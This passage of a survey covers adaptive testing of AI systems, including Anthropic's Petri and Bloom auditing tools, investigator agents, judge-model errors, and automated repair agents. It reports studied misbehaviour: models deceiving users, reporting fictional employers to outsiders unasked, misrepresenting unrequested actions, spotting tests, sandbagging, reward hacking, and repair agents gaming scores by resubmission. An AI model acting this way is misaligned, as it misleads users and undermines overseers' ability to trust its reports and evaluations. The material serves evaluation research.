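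AdaT² relies on the same assumption for its oracle, taking the expected behaviour from what the agent said during the exploratory conversations. If the agent misunderstood a rule in those conversations, AdaT² will write tests that treat the mistake as correct. The method is therefore better suited to checking whether an update has broken something than to judging whether the first version was right. Lin and colleagues used a separate language model with access to the policy to check the tests, and it found 74% to 88% of them valid, depending on the type of company.

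To test how well the method detects such changes, they made eight faulty copies each of an airline agent and a retail agent, rewriting one passage of the policy in each copy. They compared AdaT² with AgentEval, an earlier tool that uses the same exploratory conversations, and with a language model that wrote tests directly from those conversations.

| Method | Airline tests | Airline faults detected | Retail tests | Retail faults detected |
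|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaT² | 300 | 8 of 8 | 276 | 4 of 8 |
| AgentEval | 90 | 5 of 8 | 83 | 2 of 8 |
| Direct writing | 126 | 6 of 8 | 83 | 1 of 8 |

AdaT² found the most faults, but it also ran more than three times as many tests as AgentEval, so these results don't show that it would find the most faults if each method ran the same number of tests. Its ability to keep producing useful tests is still an advantage, because the other two methods stopped when they found nothing more to test. All three methods missed the same four retail faults, including one about transferring a customer to a human. The comparison also used only one set of tests per method.

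A second experiment measured how much the results of earlier tests helped. To write 50 changed tests, AdaT² needed about 52 attempts for the airline and 53 for the retailer, while random choice needed 75 and 71. A version that kept its initial preferences without learning from results needed 55 and 52. Most of the reduction therefore came from the initial preferences, which were a good guess about which instructions usually apply. Learning may have raised the share of valid airline tests from 84% to 92%, but the difference for the retailer was small, and each figure is based on three runs.

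AdaT² also tested both sides of fewer than a quarter of the boundaries. This is a serious gap, because an agent that refuses every cabin change would pass the test in which it should refuse.

### Adaptive probing and fixed replay

Safety testers often replay a fixed set of cases on each new model. In *CART*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) compared this with an adaptive loop at Microsoft Research. One language model writes a case, the system under test responds, and a judge model assesses the response. The loop first covers every category of risk, then focuses more on categories that have produced failures. It records where each case came from so that a person can review a finding or rerun the case.

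The adaptive loop had a higher failure rate and a higher average risk score than fixed replay for every system with a replay result, including agents that used simulated tools. Zhang and colleagues warn that these figures describe what the search discovered, not how often failures happen in real use. They also found that the search produced different evidence with different combinations of case writer and judge.

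Comparing the adaptive loop with fixed replay gives only limited evidence about whether feedback helps. The loop used feedback from earlier results, but it also wrote new cases, which might have found more failures than fixed replay even without feedback. Separating the two effects requires comparing the loop with an equal number of new cases written without feedback.

### How one reference program inflated the gains

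Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, made that comparison for tests of ordinary programs. They used programming-contest problems, for which many correct and faulty solutions already exist. Two fairly small language models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Qwen3.5-9B, read each problem and wrote tests, each with an input and an expected output.

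The models' own expected outputs were poor oracles. On 114 problems from a collection that Liang and colleagues had not used in developing the method, the outputs agreed with those of three accepted solutions only 28% and 50% of the time. A common shortcut is to replace the model's output with that of one accepted program. However, a program that is correct for every permitted input may still give a meaningless answer for other inputs. For example, if a problem requires at least one number and a test supplies an empty list, the accepted program might print 0 while a faulty one crashes. The shortcut would count this as a detected fault, although the test was invalid.

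A search that keeps whatever detects the most faults will therefore keep such tests. To measure the effect, Liang and colleagues started with three tests from one request to the model and added six mechanically altered versions of them. Of these nine tests, they kept up to three that detected the most faulty programs, and counted how many other faulty programs these tests detected. They then ran the chosen tests on the remaining accepted programs and removed any test on which the programs disagreed. As a control, they asked the model three separate times for three tests, which also gave nine candidates.

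All figures in the table are percentage points of faulty programs detected.

| Problems and model | Apparent gain from altering tests | Gain after the audit | Lead of separate requests after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development, Qwen2.5 | 10.6 | 0.0 | 18.8 |
| Development, Qwen3.5 | 13.4 | −1.5 | 9.7 |
| New collection, Qwen2.5 | 11.6 | 2.1 | 10.9 |
| New collection, Qwen3.5 | 12.6 | 2.2 | 6.0 |

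Asking the model again was better than altering earlier tests, although it took three requests instead of one. The single reference program had inflated the gains by 9.5 to 14.9 points. Adding a second accepted program removed most of the inflation, reducing the apparent gains to about 4 points. This precaution takes little effort where independent solutions exist, as they do for contest problems but seldom for a new system.

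Disagreement between accepted programs doesn't prove that a test is invalid. Two doctoral students examined 300 of the rejected inputs without knowing how any program had behaved. Both judged about 94% of rejected inputs invalid and 4% valid, after adjustment for how the sample was drawn. The audit therefore discards a few good tests, but far too few to explain the lost gains.

Liang and colleagues also tested a feedback loop in which, over three rounds, the model saw its earlier inputs and which faulty programs each had detected. A placebo version had the same layout and similar totals but randomly reassigned which input had detected which program. On the new collection, real feedback reduced Qwen2.5's detection rate by 6.1 points compared with separate requests and raised Qwen3.5's by 2.7 points. The placebo had almost the same effects (−6.2 and +3.2 points), so the changes apparently came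 from the longer prompt or the rough indication of progress, not from the information about which test had worked.

On 138 further problems, real feedback beat the placebo by 2.0 and 0.3 points. Neither result met the study's criteria for a worthwhile advantage or for no difference, and the 2.0-point advantage disappeared when the researchers gave both versions equal numbers of usable tests. They had also relaxed the requirements for including these problems after too few qualified. The study therefore leaves open whether detailed feedback helps, and a more capable model might make better use of it than these two did.

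## AI agents that adapt a test during the conversation, from 2025

Question generators such as ProbeLLM learn from one answer at a time, but some failures appear only in a longer exchange. For example, a bookkeeping agent can hide a mistake only after it has made one and someone has asked about it. Auditing agents are language models that hold a conversation with the system under test and use each reply to choose their next action.

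Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, initially built such agents for its own use. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three of them and reports tests on models with deliberately inserted problems. In one example, an agent examined a model's internal activity, guessed that the model recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed the guess. Anthropic used these agents in its audits of Claude 4. In October 2025 it released Petri, an open-source tool that lets other researchers run similar audits.

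### From a seed instruction to a scored transcript

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), the tool's technical report, describes an audit that works like this:

1. A person writes a seed instruction, usually a paragraph in ordinary language that describes the scenario and the behaviour to look for.
2. A language model called the auditor fills in the details. It writes the system prompt, which tells the tested model its role, and invents tools for it, such as email or a command line.
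3. The auditor plays the user. When the tested model calls a tool, the auditor makes up the result.
4. After each reply, the auditor continues, changes its approach or rolls back. Rolling back means returning to an earlier point in the conversation and trying another branch from there.
5. When the conversation ends, a judge model scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on 36 dimensions, such as deceiving the user. It picks out quotations first and bases its summary on them, because it otherwise invents more details.
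6. The researcher reads the transcripts with the most interesting scores.

Suppose the auditor is given a seed to test whether a bookkeeping agent will admit its own mistake. The auditor invents a furniture company, plays the manager and asks for the month's total. The invented records list one invoice twice, and the agent counts both entries. When the manager asks whether the total is right, the agent finds the duplicate and says so. The auditor rolls the conversation back to just before that question. This time the manager mentions that the board has already approved the figure, and the agent confirms the wrong total.

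Lee and colleagues had to replay random numbers to return their aircraft simulator to an earlier situation. Returning to an earlier point in a conversation is easier, because the tested model normally relies only on the conversation it is shown, which leaves out the abandoned branch. But models answer with some randomness. If a model had a 10% chance of misbehaving on every attempt, whatever the auditor wrote, the auditor would have a 61% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in nine branches. The researcher would need to run both of the manager's questions several times before concluding that the board's approval caused the difference.

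Early auditors rarely used rollback. When a model refused a request, some repeated it or applied more pressure, which usually produced more refusals. Others gave up after a single setback. Some models are also unreliable auditors. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, confused itself with the model it was testing in about 10% of transcripts.

### Feedback within a conversation and between batches

Petri has two feedback loops. Within a conversation, the auditor uses each reply to choose its next message. A separate auditor handles each seed, so information from one auditor doesn't reach the others. Between batches, researchers read the transcripts and rewrite the seeds or the auditor's general instructions.

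The second loop is slower, but it can correct a badly designed test. In one set of scenarios, Anthropic wanted to see whether a model working on its own would report wrongdoing to outsiders. The auditor sometimes set the model up as an assistant instead, waited for it to mention the problem, and then asked whether any authorities should know, which tested whether the model followed a hint. The researchers noticed this in the transcripts and told the auditor more clearly when the model should act independently.

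Errors by the judge affect the two loops differently. The auditor relies on its own reading of the replies, and the judge scores the conversation only after it has ended, so a wrong score can't misdirect it. But a wrong score can keep a serious transcript out of the few that a person reads, and then nobody uses that transcript to revise the seed.

### The first study

Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models. Five models took turns as auditor and judge, which gave 555 transcripts and 2,775 sets of scores for each tested model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 were roughly equal and had the best results on most dimensions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at rates that Anthropic calls concerning, mostly in extreme simulated situations.

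The averages are useful mainly for comparing models, because each includes many seeds that weren't aimed at the behaviour in question. Adding more seeds about deception, for example, would raise every model's deception score. The comparison is less reliable for Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS 120B, which often failed to call tools correctly through the service Anthropic used and so had fewer chances to misuse tools such as email.

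Several models in the study unexpectedly tried to report wrongdoing by the fictional organisations they worked for. Anthropic considers this generally inappropriate for current systems because they often see only part of a situation and misunderstand it. To find the cause, the researchers gave models routine tasks, such as summarising documents for a meeting, and placed evidence of wrongdoing deep in the files. They read transcripts from Claude Sonnet 3.7, identified four factors that might influence the behaviour, and tested several models while varying each factor. They counted only the clearest cases, which the judge had scored 9 or 10.

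| Change to the scenario | Effect on attempts to report |
|---|---|
| The model answers to a user instead of acting alone | Far fewer; it usually told the user |
| The organisation's leaders are not involved | Fewer; the model preferred to raise the matter internally |
| The "wrongdoing" is explicitly harmless, such as dumping clean water in the ocean | Fewer, but some models still tried |
| The files contain a dramatic remark, such as that a regulator must not find out | A measurable effect only on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 |

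The clean-water result is good evidence that the models were responding partly to the story's structure, since there was nothing to report. The last row shows the risk of forming hypotheses from one model's transcripts. The dramatic remarks affected that model but had no measurable effect on most of the others. The comparison controlled only the seeds, and the auditor still improvised each conversation, so two versions of a scenario could differ in more than the intended factor.

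### Later versions, a new steward and system cards

Anthropic released version 2 in January 2026. It added 70 seeds, bringing the total to 181, and several measures to make the scenarios more realistic. In the accompanying tests, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results. Grok 4 stood out for taking unrequested actions and then misrepresenting them when questioned.

Version 3 of Petri separates the auditor from the tested model in the software, so users can change one without changing the other. With this version, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation non-profit, so that people would see Petri's results as neutral. The transfer makes the tool independent of any AI developer, but a developer that audits its own model still chooses the seeds, the auditor and the judge.

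Anthropic reports that Petri has been part of its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. It publishes these assessments in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The 2026 cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 include automated audits of this kind, and Anthropic warns in both that the models can tell tests from real use. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Sonnet 4.5 with an early version of Petri and later made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research.

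### Which parts of Bloom and the investigator agents adapt

After an audit reveals a behaviour, a developer will want to know how common it is. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool that Anthropic released in December 2025 to measure this. One agent studies a description of the behaviour, and the next writes a set of scenarios that might bring it out. A third agent runs the scenarios, playing the user and the tools, and a judge scores the transcripts.

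Bloom writes all its scenarios before the first conversation starts, so no result leads to a new scenario. The agent that runs them adapts its messages to the replies, but it can't return to an earlier turn and try a different message. It stops when the behaviour appears or the conversation reaches its maximum length. The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10. As with other searches for failures, this share doesn't measure how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

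To check that Bloom detects real differences, Gupta and colleagues instructed models to show ten odd behaviours, such as becoming steadily more cheerful, and compared them with the same models without the instruction. Bloom distinguished the two versions for nine of the ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, and in the transcripts the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the instructed one.

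Version 3 of Petri incorporates Bloom. Rollback is off by default in the combined tool, according to its documentation, Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*. This is sensible for a tool that measures rates, because extra branches raise the rate by chance alone.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, took a different approach, in which nearly all the adaptation happens before the test. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained a model to write prompts that lead another model to a chosen response. They first ran ordinary prompts on the tested model and trained the investigator to guess each prompt from the response. Next, the investigator wrote several prompts for each chosen response, and training favoured the ones that made the response more likely. The last stage repeats this with a penalty for strategies that earlier versions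 of the investigator already use. The reward for prompt $x$ and response $y$ is

$$r(x, y) = \log p_m(y \mid x) - \lambda \log p_{\text{earlier}}(x \mid y)$$

where $p_m$ is the tested model's probability of giving the response, $p_{\text{earlier}}$ is the earlier investigators' probability of writing the prompt, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

One chosen response was the phrase "most inexhaustible source of magic". The investigator first learned to ask the model to repeat the phrase, which works but reveals nothing interesting. A later version wrote the opening of a J. K. Rowling quotation that the phrase completes. Suppose the repeat request works 90% of the time and earlier investigators write it with probability 0.5, while the quotation works 30% of the time and they write it with probability 0.001. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the reward is 0.24 for the repeat request and 2.25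 for the quotation, so training now favours the quotation.

The trained investigator writes one prompt and doesn't react to the reply, so it adapts less during a test than Petri's auditor does. But it writes every prompt using what it learned from many earlier responses, while Petri's auditor starts each conversation with only its instructions.

Training the investigator is harder when the behaviour is very rare, because almost every prompt gets no reward. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about Transluce's work, Schwettmann (2025) describes a mathematical lower bound that provides a smoother reward, as miss distance does in a search for collisions. She also describes preliminary experiments that vary features of the successful prompts one at a time to see which affect the behaviour, much as Anthropic did with whistleblowing.

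*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of model behaviours that Transluce published in July 2026, used both adaptive and non-adaptive searches. The adaptive search evolved prompts towards a behaviour, using access to the model's internals, while the non-adaptive search generated and tested a large volume of prompts. They found over 1,300 patterns of behaviour in six open models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, replied in Russian to an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat. Chowdhury and colleagues then sampled many more responses to estimate how often each behaviour occurs, which a single transcript cannot show. Some behaviours appeared in 1% of responses and others consistently.

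### When the model recognises the test

A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use, and simulated conversations contain many clues that they are tests. Some of Petri's early scenarios had messages dated 2024, although the tested models were trained on later data. The auditor's simulated users also used the word "curious" 233 times as often as people in real chats do, and asked 5.8 times as many questions per message.

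Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) distinguishes clues of this kind, which testers can remove, from clues in the task itself. A scenario about misusing authority, for example, has to give the model unusual authority, even if that looks suspicious. To address the removable clues, version 2 uses a classifier that checks each of the auditor's actions before the tested model sees it and requests a rewrite if the action seems implausible. The researchers also rewrote seeds to add specific names and places and make opportunities for bad behaviour less obvious.

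On Claude models, the new seeds alone reduced recognition of the test by a median of 21.7%, the classifier alone by 37.2%, and the two together by 47.3%. These figures count only cases where the model said it was in a test, so they may leave out cases where it noticed but didn't say so.

As a side effect of the changes, several models took fewer surprising actions on their own initiative. The transcripts suggested that some models had missed the opportunity to act, because it now came later and among mundane material, so the drop may not reflect better behaviour. A tester therefore needs to check that the model noticed the opportunity before counting its restraint as a pass.

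*Improving audit realism with inference time compute*, a 2026 study from a group that included the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, lets the tested model help improve its own test. The auditor drafts an action, the tested model comments on how realistic it is, and the auditor revises it. The tested model then chooses the more realistic version. To measure realism, the researchers showed the model an audit beside a real transcript and asked which was real. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the audit half the time.

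The method tripled the share of audits that Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 judged to be real, but the share stayed below 50%. The same model improved and judged the audits, which biases the results in the method's favour, though early experiments with other judges also showed improvement. The method also relies on the model's honesty, since a model could deliberately approve drafts with obvious clues that let it recognise its tests. Scores for concerning behaviour rose slightly for the two Claude models and fell slightly for GPT-5.5, so more realistic tests don't always reveal worse behaviour.

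The study also tested using the extra computation for rollback instead, raising the limit from 30 turns to 235. Audits then typically had eight or nine branches. The most concerning branch scored higher than the refined audit, but even the most realistic branch was much easier to recognise as a test. On this evidence, rollback is better for finding bad behaviour, and refinement is better for judging whether the model would behave that way in real use. But part of rollback's advantage comes from picking the worst of several attempts. A comparison with the same number of separate conversations would show how much the auditor gained from adapting.

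Another remedy is to simulate less. *Dish*, an add-on for Petri, tests a model inside a real coding product such as Claude Code, with its actual system prompt and tool definitions. The auditor writes only the user's messages and the results of tool calls. In the 2026 study, Dish made audits of coding agents more realistic for all five models, but it hardly changed how often the models mentioned being in a test.

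The UK AI Security Institute got similar results with its own more realistic set-up. Models could no longer reliably tell real tasks from the same kind of task run in the set-up. When asked, though, they could still distinguish alignment tests from harmless real use, because the scenarios themselves were recognisable as tests.

### Errors of judge models

The five judges in the first Petri study sometimes disagreed. GPT-5 rated OpenAI's models as less misaligned than the other judges did, while its ratings of other companies' models were closer to theirs. The judge o4-mini tended to give either 1 or 10 and underrated worrying transcripts. For Bloom, Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and found a rank correlation of 0.86 with Claude Opus 4.1's scores. The correlation is strong, but the sample was small, and the researchers had refined the judge's instructions while watching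 how Claude models failed.

In October 2026, Hall and Thompson measured errors on a larger scale in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* They tested AI judges, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on records of AI agents at work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had asked people to check these records for misbehaviour. At a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of good records, the strongest judges caught nearly all cases of reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on its task, and around 80% of cases of sandbagging, in which an agent hides its abilities. Settings that caught more cases also produced more false alarms.

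Hall and Thompson conclude that such judges are extremely useful for estimating how common a behaviour is, but not feasible when a tester must catch nearly every case. The first conclusion needs qualifying when the behaviour is rare. The table applies their sandbagging figures to 10,000 invented transcripts. The last row shows what a tester would estimate after correcting for the judge's errors, but assuming a false-alarm rate of 4% when the true rate is 5%.

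| | Rare behaviour | Common behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| True share of transcripts | 1% | 30% |
| Real cases flagged | 80 | 2,400 |
| False alarms | 495 | 350 |
| Share of flags that are real | 14% | 87% |
| Estimated share after the faulty correction | 2.3% | 30.9% |

The small mistake barely changes the estimate for the common behaviour but more than doubles it for the rare one, and the rare case is often the relevant one for leading models. Petri's conversations also differ from METR's records, so a judge's error rates may not carry over from one to the other.

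Judges can make errors that a false-alarm rate doesn't measure. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to investigate an attack by AI agents and found that the model often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading. A judge that does this will tend to accept an agent's excuse for breaking a rule.

Chowdhury and colleagues found that automated search often exploits gaps in a judge's instructions. One early version of their judge counted advice to put ice on the skin as encouraging self-harm. They had people label the examples the search found, then revised the instructions until the judge's verdicts consistently matched the human labels. Human review works particularly well at this stage because the search has already collected the examples the judge is most likely to get wrong.

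### Different conversations for different models

Two models that start from the same seed soon receive different messages, because the auditor responds to what each one writes. If one model lies and the other doesn't, the difference may come from the models or from the conversations. Replaying the first model's conversation to the second doesn't solve this, since the auditor's later messages would respond to things the second model never wrote. It would also favour the second model, because the auditor adapted those messages to the first. Phang and colleagues described the same bias in questions written to fool one model.

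Averaging over many seeds and several auditors reduces the problem, but the choice of auditor can still affect the result. In one Bloom experiment, a model was told to become more and more cheerful. With most auditors it scored about six points higher than the ordinary model on this behaviour, but with GPT-5 the gap was only one point.

Gupta and colleagues also ranked four Claude models by how much they favoured themselves and checked whether the ranking stayed the same when the test settings changed. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if there is no agreement among them. It was 0.66 when they varied the number of example transcripts, 0.63 for conversation length and 0.38 for how much the evaluator reasoned. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the least bias under nearly every setting, so that result is fairly secure, but the order of the other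 three depended on the settings. When testers need an exact comparison, Bloom can give every model the same single question, though the test is then no longer adaptive.

### Ideas that the auditor was given

An auditor mostly explores the idea in its seed. Anthropic found that current models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch but could turn one seed into many variants, so it advises writing detailed seeds. Naming the target behaviour helps the auditor look in the right place, but can also lead it to nudge the model being tested towards that behaviour.

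Bloom uses a language model to write its scenarios, and the model's own biases affect them. When Gupta and colleagues had different models write political questions, GPT-5's were largely neutral, while Grok 4's leaned towards the Democrats more than any other model's. A model's measured political bias could therefore depend on which model wrote the questions.

Anthropic advises seed developers to think broadly, including about behaviour that only future models might show, and to try drafts on several models. It suggests including older ones such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehave more readily and so make it easier to tell whether a scenario can bring out the behaviour at all. This saves effort, but a team that kept only the seeds that worked on old models would build a library of tests for old models' failures. Anthropic also invites outside researchers to contribute seeds, which may help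 more than improving the auditor, since they will think of situations that its own staff have not.

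## Repairing the system and testing it again

A search produces a list of failures, many of them long, repetitive or hard to reproduce. Before repairing the system, developers check that each failure recurs, reduce it to the part needed to trigger it, and group it with others that seem to share a cause. After the repair, they rerun the old tests to check that the failures are gone and nothing else has broken. They also generate new tests similar to the repaired cases.

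### Cutting a failure down

A failing test usually contains much material unrelated to the failure, which delta debugging removes automatically. *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* (2020) traces the method to bug reports for the Mozilla browser, which often included long web pages or lists of user actions. The algorithm, set out in *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*, splits the failing input into parts. It runs each part alone, then the input without that part. If a smaller version still fails, the algorithm continues with that version. Otherwise it splits the input more finely.

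Suppose a driving scenario has eight events and ends in a collision. The collision happens only if the road becomes wet (event 3) and the car ahead brakes (event 6).

| Events in the run | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 1–4; 5–8 | both pass |
| 1–2; 3–4; 5–6; 7–8 | all pass |
| 3–8 | collision, so events 1 and 2 go |
| 3, 4, 7, 8 | passes |
| 3–6 | collision, so events 7 and 8 go |
| 3; 4; 5; 6 | all pass |
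| 4, 5, 6 | passes |
| 3, 5, 6 | collision, so event 4 goes |
| 3, 6 | collision, so event 5 goes |

After 16 runs, only events 3 and 6 remain, and removing either one prevents the collision. Testers call such a case 1-minimal. A 1-minimal case isn't always the smallest possible, because removing two events together can preserve a failure that disappears when either is removed alone.

The algorithm assumes that a test gives the same result every time. If the collision happens in only 60% of runs, a reduced scenario that still contains both causes has a 40% chance of passing, and the algorithm will then keep events it could have dropped. Running each candidate five times lowers that chance to about 1% but takes up to five times as long. The method in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* saves time by accepting a reduction provisionally after one run. It repeats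 runs only when necessary, and goes back to a stored version if they don't reproduce the failure.

The study tested this on a mobile robot and on an industrial lift dispatcher that makes some of its choices at random. Each lift test contained a day's traffic, between 3,105 and 6,558 passengers. The reduced tests reproduced the failures more often than the originals did, probably because random variation has fewer chances to change the outcome in a shorter run. Selection may also explain part of the increase, since the method keeps only reductions that have reproduced the failure.

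After repeated runs, developers also have to decide whether two failures are the same one. For the robot, one grouping algorithm formed three groups from failures whose positions varied by about 5 cm, a negligible distance here. Another algorithm put them all in one group. A developer who relied on the three groups would have looked for three causes.

### Retraining on counterexamples

A programmer can often repair an ordinary program by changing the faulty line. A neural network has no such line, so developers usually retrain it on examples of what it got wrong. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, turned this into a loop and tested it on squeezeDet, a network that finds cars in road images:

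1. Choose values for 14 features of a scene, including the road, the cars and their positions, and the brightness.
2. Draw the scene by placing pictures of cars on a picture of a road. The program knows the right answer because it placed the cars.
3. Run the network. If it misses too many cars or reports too many that aren't there, save the image as a counterexample and enter its features in an "error table".
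4. Repeat until there are enough counterexamples.
5. Add half of them to the training images, keep the other half as a test set, and retrain.
6. Search for failures of the retrained network.

The original network was trained on 1,500 generated images. On 750 ordinary test images, its precision (the share of reported cars that were real) and recall (the share of real cars that it found) were both 0.98, but the search still found many failures. The next table shows the results on a test set of counterexamples from four kinds of search, after training with different additions to the training data.

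| Images added to the training set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Cropped, flipped or blurred copies | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Counterexamples from random search | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Counterexamples from evenly spread search | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Counterexamples from random search, kept well apart | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Counterexamples from cross-entropy search | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Counterexamples were clearly better than altered copies of old images. But they were also new scenes, and the study did not compare them with an equal number of new scenes chosen without regard to failure. DeepXplore's retraining experiment, which found a gain of 1% to 3%, did compare its images with random ones. The cross-entropy search was the only one of the four methods that used earlier results to choose the next image, and its counterexamples improved recall least. Evenly spread scenes probably improved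 recall more because they varied more.

The error table was a better use of earlier results. Dreossi and colleagues looked for features that recurred among the failures, such as particular car models and busy backgrounds, and restricted the search to them. In 10,000 tries, this search found 329 failures, against 103 for random search and 287 for evenly spread search. Retraining on 250 images from this search gave a precision of 0.77 and a recall of 0.88, as good as retraining on 750 images from random search.

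Explanations drawn from such a table need more care. In one set of 500 counterexamples, 13 showed a white car driving away on a forest road with the other cars facing the camera. Dreossi and colleagues concluded that the network didn't detect white cars driving away on forest roads. To support that conclusion, they would also need to know how often the network handled such scenes correctly.

They then repeated the whole loop with random search. The table shows the precision of the best network from each of the first two rounds, and of the third-round network that did best on the newest counterexamples.

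| Network | Ordinary images | Failures of the original | Failures after round 1 | Failures after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.98 | 0.70 | | |
| After round 1 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.59 | |
| After round 2 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| After round 3 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.88 |

Each retrained network did better on the kinds of failure it had trained on, but the search could still find new ones. The figures of 0.59 and 0.53 are low because each comes from a set made up entirely of that network's own errors, so the search time is more informative. The search needed about 6 hours to collect failures of the original network, 14 hours after one round of retraining and 26 after two, and the researchers gave up on the next set after more than 50 hours.

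Dreossi and colleagues call this growing difficulty an informal measure of assurance. Because the search was random, it also gives a rough estimate of the failure rate. If the sets were equally large and each image took equally long, failures were about a quarter as common after two rounds as at the start. This estimate applies to scenes from this generator, which had 35 roads and 36 car models, not to photographs from a real car.

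### A repair that reverses the error

A system can pass every test used in its repair without having learned what the developer wanted. Suppose a language model makes the mistake from the StressEval example, comparing monthly and yearly prices without converting them, so it always chooses the monthly plan, which has the smaller number. If the yearly plan is cheaper in half of a tester's 400 questions, the model gets 200 wrong. The developer trains it on 100 of those and keeps the other 100 for retesting.

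| Invented test set | Wrong before repair | Wrong after repair |
|---|---|---|
| 100 failures used in the repair | 100 | 0 |
| 100 failures kept for retesting | 100 | 0 |
| 100 fresh questions of the same kind | 50 | 50 |

The correct answer to every failed question was the yearly plan, so the model has learned to choose the yearly plan every time. It now fails on exactly the questions it used to get right. The 100 failures kept for retesting can't reveal this, because they came from the same search and have the same answer. AdaTest's users retest a repaired topic to catch shortcuts like this one.

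A useful retest set includes cases that the old system passed as well as cases it failed. Testers should set it aside before the repair begins and never let the people or programs doing the repair see it. Preferably, it should come from a different person or generator than the original tests, so that it doesn't repeat their wording.

Even a hidden test set becomes less reliable if developers use its results to choose between repairs. If 20 attempted repairs each leave a true failure rate of 10%, the best-scoring one will fail only about 5 of 100 retest cases on average, purely by luck. The developers then need an unused test set to measure the chosen repair's true failure rate.

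### Automated researchers and their hidden tests

AI agents can now try far more repairs than people can, which makes this kind of luck a bigger problem. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that repairs safety failures by further training, and reports that the agent did better than methods that don't adapt to results. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) separates its tests more elaborately. For each of ten problems, such as deception or obeying instructions hidden in a document, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for ways to retrain a small open model. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

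The agents saw their scores on three to five benchmarks, but not the test questions. On each benchmark, a repair's score was the share it closed of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a repair that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero overall.

The researchers hid one more benchmark for each problem from the agents. For the problem of hidden instructions, this benchmark tested a model that used tools, which none of the visible benchmarks did. On all ten problems, the repair that scored best on the visible benchmarks beat the untrained model on the hidden one. The researchers then used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading repairs, and tested their choice with Petri, whose auditor generated new conversations. Petri's results did not influence the choice. The chosen repairs did better than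 the untrained models on almost every problem and conversation length, and worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

This is good evidence that the repairs worked beyond the visible benchmarks, but in a further experiment, repairs developed on a single benchmark generalized poorly. When a team of agents saw only one benchmark for hidden instructions, its best repair closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two related benchmarks it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, where the negative figure means the repair made the model worse. Three other teams each worked on a single benchmark for harmful requests, and their average change on the benchmarks they hadn't seen was also close to zero.

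Above a certain point, higher scores on the visible benchmarks also stopped predicting better audit results. For deception, where a lower Petri score is better, the untrained model scored 7.5, a repair near the middle of the benchmark ranking scored 5.4, and the top-ranked repair scored 5.7. The extra searching needed to get from the middle to the top had no measurable effect on the audit. Chen and colleagues tested only four repairs for each of two problems, so this pattern may not hold generally.

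The check for side effects was weaker. Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten models, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points for five of them, although Anthropic's summary of the study states that the repairs did not degrade the models' abilities. These repairs passed because the check rejected only drops too large to be chance, and with so few questions, a drop had to exceed about 11 to 13 points to be rejected. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse in abilities but doesn't establish that they are unchanged.

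They also looked for cheating, and found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. None of the 39 was reported as a repair, but the monitor was the same model as the agents, Claude Opus 4.8, and may have failed to recognise some kinds of cheating.

In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 repaired an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which then closed 65% of the gap on Petri, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The agent was trying to raise the Petri score, so the 65% is comparable to the main study's results on visible benchmarks and isn't an independent check.

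Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated safety research could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. This risk is smaller for problems that have good public benchmarks, but the warning applies fully where nobody knows how to write the hidden test.

### Evidence for approval

An assessor deciding whether to approve a system can use a valid failure directly, because it proves that the fault exists. A passed retest is evidence only that a particular repair works on cases like those in the retest set. Neither result gives the failure rate in use, which requires tests drawn at random or weighted for how the search chose them. If a search finds no failures, the value of that result depends on how good the search was. One way to check the search is to run it on an older version of the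 system with known faults and count how many it finds.

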